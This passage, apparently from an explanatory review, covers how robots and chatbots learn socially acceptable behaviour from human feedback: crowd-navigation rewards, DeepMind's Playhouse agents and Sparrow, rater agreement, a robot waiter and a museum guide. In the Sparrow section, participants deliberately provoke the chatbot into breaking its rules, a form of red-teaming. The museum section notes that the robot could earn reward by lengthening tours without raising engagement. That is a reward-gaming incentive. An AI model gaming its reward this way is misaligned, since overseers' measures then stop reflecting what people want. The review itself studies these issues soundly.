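The learned reward added 9 points with the older network and 7 with the new one. The score is the sum of two five-point answers multiplied by 10, so the average gain of 8 points is 0.4 of a point per question. The robot with the hand-written reward already averaged 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With eight participants, a few generous answers could explain much of the difference. The versions also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

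NaviSTAR's results also show why a computed score can't replace these ratings. Its "social score" combines travel time, closeness to pedestrians and failures. In simulations that varied the number of pedestrians, the new network with the hand-written reward scored higher than the older network with the learned one, by 99.2 to 95.7 in the smallest crowd. People who met the two robots rated them in the opposite order, 86 to 89. When the simulated robot had a narrow field of view like the real one's, the scores gave the same order as the people's ratings. With only the score, a team could have ranked either robot first, depending on which simulation it ran.

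### Rules that write the comparisons

Asking people again and again is slow. According to *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), researchers who adapt robots to people's preferences began with repeated interaction and later turned to recorded data to reduce their dependence on it. (Some robots keep what people tell them as written rules instead.)

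Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, replace the raters with a program that generates 2,000 comparisons from fixed criteria. The program ranks a segment without a collision above one with a collision. If the two tie on collisions, it ranks the segment that brings the robot closer to its goal higher. It then adjusts the strength of the preference according to how often the robot entered a danger zone around a pedestrian.

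A segment with more progress gets a preference of 0.7, and the danger zones can change this by less than 0.1. As long as the faster segment doesn't hit anyone, it is always preferred with at least 0.6, however often it crowds people. These criteria would favour the drinks robot's route through the conversation over the route around it. The criteria are themselves a hand-written ranking of what matters, which the Bradley–Terry model only converts into numbers, although Chen and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid designing a reward by hand.

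SPLC nevertheless outperformed a reward learned from human-labelled comparisons. With three different learning algorithms, its robots reached the goal without a collision in 94.6%, 95.4% and 90.6% of 500 tests, compared with 93.2%, 82.6% and 62.2% for the human-labelled version. The first difference is seven tests and could easily be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the subjectivity of human annotators.

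A simpler reason to expect this result is that the tests measure collisions and progress, the two things SPLC's criteria reward most. In the third pairing, the human-labelled robot collided slightly less often, in 7.0% of tests against 7.4%, but lost because it ran out of time in 30.8%. It may have been too cautious to be useful, or it may have waited for people in a way they would have appreciated. Nobody rated either robot, and the demonstration on a real robot, which avoided five pedestrians, didn't include ratings either.

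A program that stands in for human raters is useful for testing a learning method. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), a synthetic user compares robot actions, each simulated 50 times because pedestrians can respond in different ways. The synthetic user follows a known formula, which sometimes gives extra weight to risk, so the researchers can check whether the learner recovers the right reward.

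### Answers collected once

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses human answers but collects them only once. It starts from recordings of people driving robots around a university campus. Annotators watched the footage from the robot's camera and answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could turn left, whether it could accelerate and whether it was in danger or doing badly. They could carry an answer forward until the scene changed, so the roughly 140,000 frames represent far fewer separate judgements.

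Software turns the answers into a ranking of possible movements. The human driver's movement normally comes first, and others rank lower the more they differ from it. The answers set how steeply the scores fall on each side. If the annotator reports danger, a corrective movement, usually slower and with a sharp turn, replaces the driver's at the top. The reward model learns from the whole ranking through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. It calculates the probability of a ranking by multiplying the probability that the top option comes first by the probability that the second comes first among the rest, and so on down the ranking.

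The robot that learned from these rewards reached its goal in 80%, 90% and 80% of trials in three real settings with pedestrians, compared with 50%, 10% and 0% for the same algorithm with a hand-written reward. The differences are large, although there were only 10 trials per setting. Its path was also closer to one that a human driver took, with a maximum separation of about 1.1 metres in the first setting, compared with 3.7 metres for the hand-written reward. Most of these studies don't compare the robot with human-controlled behaviour at all, but this comparison covers only routes on a map, and a robot can follow a considerate person's route while braking late or passing at the wrong moment. Seneviratne and colleagues call some of the paths socially compliant because of how the robot moved around pedestrians, but they didn't ask the pedestrians.

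Because good drivers rarely get into trouble, HALO's team recorded about 100 extra scenes that stop just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour. These scenes helped to cover the mistakes the researchers expected, but couldn't cover all the mistakes the finished robot made. Seneviratne and colleagues report that the robot sometimes avoids an obstacle and then turns back into it once the obstacle has left the camera's view. A rater watching the current robot could give those clips low ratings in the next round, but HALO has no next round unless somebody records and annotates the new failures.

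### Norms taken from recorded games

Researchers can do more without live raters when good behaviour can be scored. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Players start with 50 points, lose some for changing speed and gain 50 for crossing first. A collision erases the score and deducts 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian.

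The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 games and drew three principles. The outcome should become clear early, one side should claim priority while the other yields, and the side with the better starting position should usually go first. They put these principles into the instructions for a language model and trained a small, fast network to copy the model's decisions. Then 24 new people played against the network, believing their opponents might be human.

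The two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a network whose model had received no guidance on norms, and 43% higher than when people played each other. The unguided model played poorly, which inflates the first comparison. Telling the model to put avoiding collisions first brought most of the improvement, and the three principles added another 12%. The principles helped the humans as well as the agent, since people earned more points with this opponent than with any other version.

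In games between programs, an agent trained only on the best human games did worse than agents also trained on poor ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that it never learned to recover when coordination failed, which is also why HALO's team added bad recordings.

The experiment shows that norms extracted from recordings can work with strangers who gave no ratings. But the crossing game has only two players, who move in straight lines, and its designers set the penalties for collisions and delays in advance. A player could also earn many points with an opponent and still find it pushy, which the score would not reflect.

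## Simulated helpers and a chatbot judged by paid raters

Raters find it hard to compare two clips that show different tasks. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) had agents do whatever people asked in a simulated house. No two recordings were alike, so raters judged moments within a single recording instead. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had raters compare a chatbot's replies and also judge its conduct against written rules. Both teams worked at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). Researchers have since changed both methods, mostly by using other models for more of the judging.

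### Marking moments in a recording

The simulated house, called the Playhouse, has rooms, furniture and loose objects in a new arrangement for each session. Two players move around in it and chat by text. The "setter" makes up instructions and questions, and the "solver" carries them out or answers.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained an agent to imitate the solvers. According to Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), agents without this training move at random and talk nonsense, which gives people almost nothing to judge. People then played as setters with the imitation agent. In some sessions, a second person watched and took over the agent's avatar when it was failing, which added examples of mistakes and how to correct them.

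Raters watched these recordings later, from the solver's viewpoint. They could move back and forth through a five-minute episode and click on any moment to mark it as progress or a mistake. They made about 14 marks per episode, or 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes. Most episodes had only one rater, so most of the data doesn't show whether another person would have marked the same moments.

The instructions to raters determined what the agent could learn. Raters were told to give a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant to the instruction. If the setter wanted an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck was positive and wandering into a different room was negative. Only one of the examples, knocking over other objects, is even close to a matter of manners.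 Read literally, the criteria would give even an unrequested courtesy a negative mark, because it is irrelevant to the instruction.

### From marks to a reward

The reward model gives each moment t a value U(t), an estimate of how well the episode has gone so far. To train it, software picks two moments from the same episode and looks at the marks between them:

- If all the marks are positive, the later moment should have the higher value.
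- If all the marks are negative, the earlier moment should have the higher value.
- If there are no marks, the two values should be about equal.
- If there are marks of both kinds, the software ignores the pair.

Suppose the solver picks up the duck after 10 seconds, enters the bedroom after 30 and drops the duck on the floor after 40, and the rater marks all three events. The model learns that second 20 is better than second 5, and that second 35 is better than second 45. It learns nothing from comparing second 5 with second 45, because the marks between them conflict.

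Each usable pair goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as two separate clips would.

The agent's reward for each step is the change in value:

reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

These rewards add up to the final value minus the starting value. An agent that keeps picking up the duck and putting it down therefore adds nothing to the episode's total, provided each put-down lowers the value as much as the pick-up raised it. If the software had given a fixed bonus for every pick-up, the agent could have kept raising its total this way.

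Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all marks as equally important. This would be a serious weakness for judging manners, because a grave offence would count no more than a fumbled grab. The single value also has the same problem as the blended signal in Tetris, since several marks for progress could outweigh one for rudeness.

For the reinforcement learning, the software rebuilt the house from a recorded session and replayed the setter's behaviour while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter can't answer a clarifying question and, like the simulated pedestrians in the crowd studies, can't step back or object when the agent gets in its way. The researchers tried replacing the replay with a second agent that imitated human setters. Solvers trained this way did about as well with live people as those trained with replays, but worse in a test with difficult instructions.

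### Better helpers, judged on the errand

In the final test, people gave the agent instructions live, about 3.5 per five-minute session, and judged whether it had succeeded. The agent trained on the marks succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained only by imitation. Abramson and colleagues report this as 92% of the human success rate in some parts of the paper and 93% in others, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time.

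Neither extra training nor model size explains the improvement. In a scripted task where the agent had to put one object next to another, further imitation training stopped helping after about 700,000 updates, while adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. The agent also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. Another agent, trained on rewards that programmers had written for six scripted tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions that people made up, which is a good reason to use human judgements.

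The researchers also tried repeated rounds, on the single task of building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had raters mark them, trained a new agent, and then collected another 66,000 episodes with that one. Google DeepMind gives the success rates:

| Who built the tower | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent trained by imitation alone | 28% |
| Agent after one round of feedback | 57% |
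| Agent after two rounds | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The first round closed 88% of the gap between the imitation agent and people (29 of 33 points), and the second took the agent past the human level. Abramson and colleagues plausibly suggest that a second round helps because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, so it needs new marks as the agent changes. But the second round also more than doubled the data, so the experiment can't show whether the agent improved because the data was newer or because there was more of it.

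The gains were larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions. The researchers also warn that marks on individual moments could make an agent short-sighted, so that it avoids an action raters have often marked as a mistake even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. For example, a solver that has to knock down a bad tower before building a good one might hesitate.

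All of these figures measure how often the agent completed its task. A setter who found the agent irritating would still have recorded a success if it built the tower. The study is strong evidence that raters' marks on recordings can correct a complicated agent in whatever respect the raters are told to look for. It is very weak evidence about social acceptability, because almost no raters were told to look for that. The same interface would have let them mark, for example, the moments when the solver got in the other player's way.

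DeepMind's later work focused on adding environments rather than making agents' behaviour more socially acceptable. SIMA, the agent in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), used the Playhouse as one of several environments. Google DeepMind (2024) lists nine commercial video games from eight studios, plus four research environments. People still evaluated the agent. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, which departs further from the original method. It practises inside a learned model of the game Minecraft, so it can replay a session without the real game, and a learned reward model detects whether it has succeeded in these imagined scenes. This saves a lot of simulation, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without human judgements of whether its behaviour bothers anyone, since success at a Minecraft task is much easier to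 recognise.

### Sparrow's two reward models

Glaese and colleagues asked raters about the conduct of Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can search the web for evidence. Participants found its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by its evidence 78% of the time, according to Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). Sparrow was trained on two kinds of judgement, with a separate reward model for each.

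One kind was an ordinary preference comparison, in which participants chose their favourite of several replies to the same message. A chatbot can easily produce such replies, so participants didn't have to compare different errands.

The other kind concerned 23 written rules, which the researchers based on existing studies of harmful language and on expert advice. The rules forbid, for example, threats, insults and claiming to be a person. Participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule in conversation and judged whether it had. The researchers trained the rule model on these conversations to predict violations. Its input includes the text of a rule as well as the conversation, so one model can cover all the rules.

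Provoking the chatbot produces more rule violations per judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot breaks a rule in 1 of every 100 ordinary conversations. A thousand judgements would then give the rule model only 10 violations to learn from. If people trying to make the chatbot break a rule succeed a quarter of the time, a thousand judgements would give it 250. Provocation also reveals behaviour that a polite tester would never see, such as how the chatbot responds to insults.

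Both models contribute to the reward in reinforcement learning, so a very appealing reply could still earn the highest reward despite a predicted violation. STAR's filter would have prevented this.

### Violations before and after

Participants who tried to trick the trained Sparrow model into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Google DeepMind reports that the original model broke the rules roughly three times as often under the same kind of pressure, which would be about 24%. If the reference level is zero violations, training closed about two-thirds of the gap. Zero may be too strict, because a person answering in Sparrow's place would presumably break a rule sometimes too. Without a figure for people, there is no way to tell how close Sparrow came to human conduct.

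The 8% violation rate was also measured while participants were trying to provoke violations, and the rate in ordinary conversations was probably much lower. However, the participants had limited time and motivation, so a determined user with weeks to spare might succeed more often.

Results differed between rules, and for some rules Sparrow did no better than the original model. A team that had collected only an overall judgement of harm would have seen the average fall and might not have noticed these differences.

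Glaese and colleagues also found that training on preferences alone raised the number of violations. This counts against the hope that asking people what they like is enough to produce good conduct, but it isn't very surprising. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a user asks how to hotwire a car and Sparrow declines. A rater choosing the more useful of two replies could easily prefer one with the instructions. Like the guest who gets the drink, the rater judges the help as its recipient, and the car's owner doesn't get to rate it.

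### A bias that no single reply reveals

Sparrow still showed social bias after training on the rules, and its bias scores rose in tests of stereotyping. Glaese and colleagues call such biases "distributional" because they appear in the pattern of many replies.

Suppose a user describes a collision between a young driver and an old one, doesn't say who caused it, and asks who was at fault. If the chatbot names the old driver, a rater may see a poor guess but no insult or threat. If it names the old driver in 80 of 100 such stories, it is biased. Raters who judge one conversation at a time can't see this bias, however careful they are or however well the rule is worded.

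It is less clear why bias would increase during training. One possibility is that raters prefer definite answers, so the chatbot learns to guess when it would previously have said it couldn't tell, and its guesses follow stereotypes. Whatever the cause, more judgements of the same kind wouldn't fix it. Developers would have to show raters many replies side by side, or use a program to count how often the chatbot picks each group and include that count in the reward.

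### A general mark and a named rule

A general judgement of "better" or "worse" can cover anything a person notices, including faults that nobody thought to write down. If Sparrow were condescending, raters could vote against condescending replies even though no rule mentioned tone. But as with the crowd robots' clips, the trainer would learn only which replies lost, not why.

When raters judge a response against a named rule, they give a reason along with the verdict. If a chatbot keeps posing as a human, the developers can see which rule it is breaking, ask participants to try to make it break that rule, and add the new conversations to the training data. They can also give the rule more weight without changing anything else. They can't do any of this with general votes, because a lie about being human and a dull answer both count as a loss.

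Raters also agree more about specific rules than general ones. In the Sparrow study, their agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for a general one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This fits what Dai and colleagues found when they separated a chatbot's helpfulness from its harmlessness. But agreement on specific rules was still far from perfect, so writing the rule down removes only part of the disagreement.

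The marks in the house recordings show when something went wrong, which a rule judgement on a long conversation may not, but they don't give a reason. A team could collect both the time and the reason by asking raters to attach a rule to each negative mark. This would take raters longer per episode but give the reward model much more information, especially for robots, where a rude approach and a clumsy handover can occur within a few seconds of each other.

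Raters judge whether a reply broke a rule, not whether the rule is a good one, so better labelling can't fix a bad rule. A chatbot could follow all 23 rules and still be unacceptable to the people who use it, or break one in a way that nobody minds. Google DeepMind describes Sparrow's rules as preliminary and wants affected groups to help write better ones. It also notes that the work covered only English, and that other languages and cultures may need different rules.

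### How consistently raters apply written rules

More recent studies better show how often two people agree when they judge conduct against the same text. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six people judged whether replies committed a particular violation. Two people judged each of the 90 replies, and they agreed on 88.9%.

Some of that agreement would occur even if both people were guessing, and researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

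kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For EUDAIMONIA, kappa was 0.76, which implies that the raters would have agreed on about 54% of the replies by chance. Their agreement beyond chance was roughly three-quarters of the maximum possible.

*UDHRBench* (2026) reports similar consistency for a much broader text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two annotators labelled chatbots' answers as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed on 81.9% of the 270 answers that both judged, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.80. But they had also written the questions, so they probably shared an understanding of the rules that hired raters wouldn't have.

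Kappa can be misleading when violations are rare. *SpecEval* (2025) had three paid annotators judge each of 60 replies against statements from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Kappa was low, which the researchers attribute to most replies complying. *TenetBench* (2026), in which specialists judged Russian-language replies against professional codes of ethics, contains an extreme case. On a separate scale for task quality, 98.2% of the ratings were the same label. The pair of raters who agreed least still agreed 94.9% of the time, yet kappa fell to zero. This can happen if one rater gives every item the common label and the other gives it to 94.9% of them, because the first rater's labels then carry no information.

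So a low kappa may mean that raters can't apply the rule, or only that the chatbot rarely breaks it. Sparrow's method of provoking violations also helps with this, because it gives raters a more even mix of answers that break the rule and answers that don't. UDHRBench similarly ensured that at least a third of the answers in its check were misaligned.

TenetBench used one adjudicator to settle disagreements between raters, and about a quarter of the ratings for norm violations went to this person. Each reply therefore has a definite label, but in the adjudicated cases the "human judgement" that a model has to match may be largely one specialist's opinion.

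### Models that read the rules

In several of these studies, a language model does most of the judging and people mainly check its judgments. EUDAIMONIA's model judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement between raters. With only 90 replies, the difference could easily be due to chance. In SpecEval, each annotator agreed with the model judges at least as well, on average, as with the other annotators.

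*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three language models from different companies. All six labelled conversations using the same written constitution, a detailed set of definitions. The models were unanimous more often than the humans in all three categories of harm. The gap was widest for non-violent crime, where the models were unanimous in 84.2% of cases.

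The researchers then looked at all 91 conversations where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about intent. Human annotators repeatedly treated the categories as exclusive. For example, if they thought a conversation belonged under financial harm, they left it out of non-violent crime, although the constitution allowed both. They had partly misunderstood the task, and training could reduce such errors. But the constitution changes often, and the researchers argue that retraining every group of annotators after each revision would cost too much, whereas a model simply reads the new version.

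That argument is convincing for the clerical part of the work, because a model can check thousands of replies against a long definition without getting tired or forgetting part of it. Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the three models learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. For example, they could all apply a rule too literally and still agree. And even if a model applies a rule more consistently than people do, its judgments won't show that the people on the receiving end have come to find the rule itself unreasonable.

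## A robot waiter corrected by speech and facial expression

A customer can tell a robot waiter whether it has stopped too close, and is a better judge of this than any annotator. But customers are there to eat and drink, so few would rate every approach. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* (McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes, 2022) tested two ways of getting customers' judgements during service. One version of the robot learned from what customers said, and another from their facial expressions.

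### From crowd labels to a single customer

McQuillin and colleagues first built a dataset about how a robot waiter should position itself and move as it approaches people, with labels from an online survey. (MannersDB holds similar judgements about household tasks.) They trained the robot's policy on these survey labels before adapting it to individual customers. The robot therefore didn't have to learn everything by trial and error with customers, but the labels could only teach it what people in general considered appropriate.

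The robot then adapted to the customer in front of it. In the implicit version, software estimated the customer's feelings from their facial expression and turned the estimate into a reward. In the explicit version, the reward came from the customer's spoken replies.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how either reward can change the policy. Suppose the crowd labels gave stopping close to the customer a value of 0.6 and stopping a step farther back a value of 0.45. The robot stops close, and the customer says it is too near, which counts as −1. With a step size of 0.2, the value of stopping close moves a fifth of the way towards the reward, from 0.6 to 0.28, so the robot stops farther back next time. If the software instead detects a faint frown and scores it −0.1, the value falls only to 0.46 and the robot stops close again. A second such frown would make it stop farther back.

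A spoken complaint can also name the fault, such as "too close" or "too slow", but the robot loses that information if the software converts both complaints to −1.

### Four versions and 21 customers

The study compared four versions of the robot:

| Version | Starting point | What changed the robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Nothing |
| Pre-trained | Crowd labels | Nothing |
| Explicit feedback | Crowd labels | Spoken replies |
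| Implicit feedback | Crowd labels | Facial expressions |

All 21 participants interacted with every version, and each version carried out four tasks. McQuillin and colleagues report that participants found both adaptive versions more enjoyable and more sociable than the other two, and their positioning more appropriate. Of these ratings, positioning is the closest to a measure of social acceptability, while enjoyment is closer to a measure of satisfaction.

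The pre-trained version is the baseline. Every participant rated all four versions, so a few unusually generous raters would not raise the scores of only one. But the study did not include a robot under human control, so it can't show how far the feedback closed the gap between the robot and a tactful human waiter.

McQuillin and colleagues recorded faces and spoken replies in all four conditions, even though each adaptive version used only one of the two. Giving feedback therefore can't explain the adaptive versions' higher ratings, because participants also gave it to the robots that didn't adapt. However, some of the difference may reflect people's annoyance at telling a robot it is too close and then watching it do the same again, as well as better positioning by the robots that used the feedback.

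The people who gave the feedback also gave the final ratings. That is reasonable for a robot that adapts to one customer, whose opinion matters most. But because no one else rated the robot, the study can't show whether a policy adjusted for one person would suit other customers.

### Why speech did better

In a later paper, *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Gunes and Churamani (2023) add that participants preferred the explicit version for its adaptability and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they said. Gunes and Churamani conclude that a robot doing a task like waiting tables can't rely on emotion alone and also needs explicit feedback about the task.

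The conclusion is plausible, but this rating is weak evidence for it. The implicit version ignored what participants said, so it was unlikely to score well on a question about adapting to their words. The positioning ratings are a fairer test, and both adaptive versions scored higher on them than the pre-trained one.

With only four tasks, customers also have little time to tire of replying, which favours explicit feedback. Gunes and Churamani note that people tend to give more positive than negative explicit feedback and sometimes ignore a robot's mistakes. Facial expressions take no effort from the customer, so they might become relatively more useful over a longer period. The study didn't test a robot that used both signals. Such a robot could have learned from the customer's face when the customer said nothing.

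### What a smile can mean

A person may smile at a joke, an error or the robot's appearance. Laughter is a sensible reward for a robot that tells jokes, because the jokes are meant to make people laugh, but a robot waiter's customer might laugh because they like the service or because the robot has just put the drink on the wrong table.

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) recorded such reactions outside the laboratory. They put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional errors, such as failing to put a cup under the machine. Participants laughed in response to 35% of the 43 errors. They also laughed when no error was happening in 33% of the 39 interactions.

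The two percentages cover different lengths of time. An interaction lasted about five and a half minutes on average and an error was much shorter, so people probably laughed more often per minute around errors. Laughter may therefore give a robot useful information, but a robot that treated every laugh as approval would have rewarded itself for about a third of its errors.

Many reactions had nothing to do with the robot, because people also responded to their phones, to each other and to things around them. Groups produced more of these irrelevant signals than individuals, which is a problem for a robot waiter because customers often sit in groups and talk to each other. People also vary in how they react. *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) cites an earlier study in which no two participants reacted in the same way to the same error.

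A person who knows the context can often work out what a facial expression means. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a robotics researcher at Yale, describes a woman who looked confused and upset while playing Space Invaders with an artificial partner. The woman had just lost a life for the first time, but her expression looked like disapproval of her partner. Face-reading software usually lacks this context. Gunes and Churamani found that standard models labelled people who were concentrating on work as surprised or unhappy. A robot waiter using one of these models might back away from a customer who is concentrating on the menu.

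### Displeasure that doesn't show

People who dislike what a robot does often don't show it, so better software for interpreting their reactions would not be enough. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) found this in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, in which 40 participants each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with an animated face. The researchers scripted four kinds of mistake, several of which are bad manners as well as poor communication: interrupting, saying too much, saying too little and making irrelevant comments.

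After replying to each of the robot's remarks, participants pressed a button to indicate whether the remark had been mistaken or inappropriate. They marked 27.2% of the 2,600 exchanges as one or the other. The researchers then trained models to predict these judgements from video of the participants' faces. The models did barely better than chance, although the same approach could recognise confusion in short clips of people with exaggerated expressions.

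Human raters who watched the videos caught only around half of the mistakes that the researchers had scripted. Suppose raters would also miss half of the exchanges that participants marked, and never raise a false alarm. Then 86.4% of all exchanges would look fine, including 13.6% that contained a mistake the raters missed. A robot that read faces as well as a person does, and took a calm face as approval, would be wrong in about one in six of the exchanges that looked fine.

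Participants in this study knew they could object with the button, so they may have felt less need to show their displeasure to the robot. A customer without a button might frown more, or might stay polite, particularly with other people at the table.

Researchers have also tried using brain signals instead of facial expressions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that turns these signals into rewards for a simulated robot arm, which had to move objects around obstacles. The arm did much better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with a detailed hand-written reward. Brain signals might reveal displeasure that people hide. However, few café customers would agree to have their brain activity measured, and the experiment tested how well the arm did its task, not whether people found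 its behaviour socially acceptable.

Combining the signals is a more practical option. *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots from Explicit and Implicit User Feedback* (Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that chooses activities using both users' stated opinions and estimates from the interaction. Candon, who began with facial reactions, now also combines the two kinds of feedback. Her current system learns from a button and from what people do while making a pizza with the robot. For example, if someone puts aside an object the robot has just handed them, it was probably the wrong object at that moment. Putting the object aside is easier to interpret than a frown because it concerns something the robot did.

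Candon also suggests that a visible reaction might be a good moment to ask for explicit feedback. Janssens and colleagues similarly recommend that robots ask when they need to know. A waiter could respond to a frown by asking "Am I too close?" instead of treating the frown as the answer. The waiter would still miss customers who are displeased but don't show it, unless it sometimes asked people who looked content.

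### Emotion as part of the situation

*Deep Q-network for social robotics using emotional social signals* (Belo, Azevedo and colleagues, 2022) uses a person's emotion to help a robot choose its next action, whereas the waiter used emotion to judge the action it had just taken. The network, SocialDQN, receives camera images, the direction of the person's attention, and which of six basic emotions their face expresses. From these, it has to work out whether the person wants to interact and choose an action accordingly.

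The cause of an expression matters less for this purpose, because it is probably sensible to leave an angry-looking person alone whether they are angry at the robot or about a phone call. The six categories may still be too crude. Gunes and Churamani consider them mostly irrelevant to real interactions with robots, where people are more often concentrating or mildly annoyed than disgusted or afraid.

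SocialDQN trained with simulated people over thousands of episodes, because that many trials with a real robot would take too long and wear it out. Belo and colleagues report that it learned to collect high rewards and conclude that the robot therefore behaves in a socially acceptable way. That follows only if the rewards match what people find acceptable. Because the training used simulated people, the results can't show whether live reactions would have corrected its mistakes.

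### A museum guide that learned to keep visitors

Lindsey, a robot guide at The Collection, a museum in Lincoln in the UK, learned from visitors' live reactions. Visitors liked to start its tours, but in an early period they finished only about 18% of them. The robot had kept to a fixed order of exhibits and asked visitors whether they wanted more detail. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) let it choose the order and decide when to add a longer description.

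About once a second, a model used the robot's camera to score visitors' engagement from 0 to 1. Software averaged the scores over each action, such as describing an exhibit, and sorted the result into low, medium or high. The robot then received a random reward from the corresponding third of the scale. The average reward was therefore 1/6 for low engagement, 1/2 for medium and 5/6 for high.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide point out that longer tours tend to earn more reward because every reward is positive. Ten actions with a barely interested visitor earn as much on average as two with a fascinated one. The robot can therefore increase its total reward by making tours longer, even if visitors don't become more interested.

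After each tour, the algorithm updated its estimates and planned the next tour, giving a larger bonus to actions the robot had tried less often. With ten steps of a tour left, an action tried four times in the same situation got a bonus of about 0.6, while one tried 100 times got about 0.1. Because the bonus shrank with repeated tries, the robot experimented early on and later relied more on what had worked.

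The robot learned for eight weeks from December 2021. Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than before, and the completion rate rose by over 30%. If that is a relative increase on the earlier 18%, more than three-quarters of tours still ended early. The robot then went back to the old fixed tours for two weeks, and the results returned to about their previous level. This is good evidence that the new policy, rather than a general change in visitors after the pandemic closures, kept people on the tour.

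It is weaker evidence that learning from engagement was responsible. The new version also stopped asking visitors whether they wanted more detail, which could have changed how long they stayed. A robot that chose the order and level of detail at random would have been a better comparison.

Detected engagement fell during the learning period, even though the robot was supposed to maximise it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suspect that face masks made visitors' engagement harder to detect. But detected engagement was also lower during learning than in the following two weeks, which masks would explain only if fewer visitors were wearing them by then. Another possibility is that the robot kept the attention of mildly interested visitors who would previously have walked away, which lowered the average.

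Visitors who seemed less engaged at the first stop were more likely to leave. But engagement was lower under the new policy than under the old one, even though tours were longer. Neither measure shows whether visitors found the robot's behaviour acceptable, and the researchers report no visitor ratings of it. A visitor may stay out of politeness, and some may have found it presumptuous that the robot no longer asked before giving a longer talk. A score based on the people taking the tour would also give little weight to other visitors who only wanted the robot to stop blocking a display case.

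### Whether the correction lasts

The museum study showed that a policy could keep working for weeks, but with a changing crowd of visitors. In the waiter study, the same people went through only four tasks per version, so the study can't show whether they would still like the learned position on their next visit. A customer may want more space on a busy evening than on a quiet one, or may stop minding a close approach once the robot is familiar.

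A robot waiter can also adapt too much to a customer's reactions. Gunes and Churamani describe a study in which people solving logic puzzles preferred a robot tutor with varied behaviour to one that settled on one behaviour over time. In another study, 20 people clearly preferred a wellbeing coach that continually personalised its behaviour to one that only adapted to emotion. Continued learning may therefore be better than finding the right behaviour once and keeping it.

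A proper test for the waiter would bring the same customers back several weeks later. Some would meet a robot that had kept what it learned from them, and others would meet one reset to the crowd labels. If both groups rated the robot's position as equally appropriate, the earlier feedback would have had no lasting benefit.

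## A robot tutor and a running coach whose actions a person approves first

People can only rate what a robot has already done, so the robot waiter had to stop too close before a customer could object. In a café, such a mistake causes a moment of discomfort, but a child or a patient who loses trust in a robot may not give it another chance. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, argue that a robot in a school or a clinic therefore has to behave acceptably from its first session, when it has learned almost nothing. It also has to learn from few examples, because each one takes someone's time, and from teachers who aren't roboticists.

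Senft and colleagues use approval feedback so that a person can stop a robot's bad action before a child sees it. Training in a simulator would also spare children the robot's mistakes, but they think that simulated people are too predictable to prepare a robot for real ones.

### How SPARC works

Researchers often run "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a person operates a robot that seems to act by itself. This keeps the robot's behaviour appropriate but is tiring for the operator. Senft, Baxter and colleagues, in *SPARC*, proposed that the robot learn from its operator and gradually take over the work. They called the method "supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies", or SPARC. It works like this:

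1. The robot starts without a policy. A teacher picks each action on a tablet and the robot performs it.
2. The software stores every action together with a description of the situation in which the teacher chose it.
3. The robot compares the current situation with the stored ones and begins to propose actions, which appear on the tablet.
4. The teacher accepts the proposal, replaces it with a different action or blocks it.
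5. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay, on the assumption that it was acceptable.
6. When training ends, the software accepts every proposal automatically and the robot runs alone.

Actions that the teacher picks or accepts get a score of 1, and proposals she blocks get −1. If she replaces a proposal, the robot learns from the replacement and not from its own proposal.

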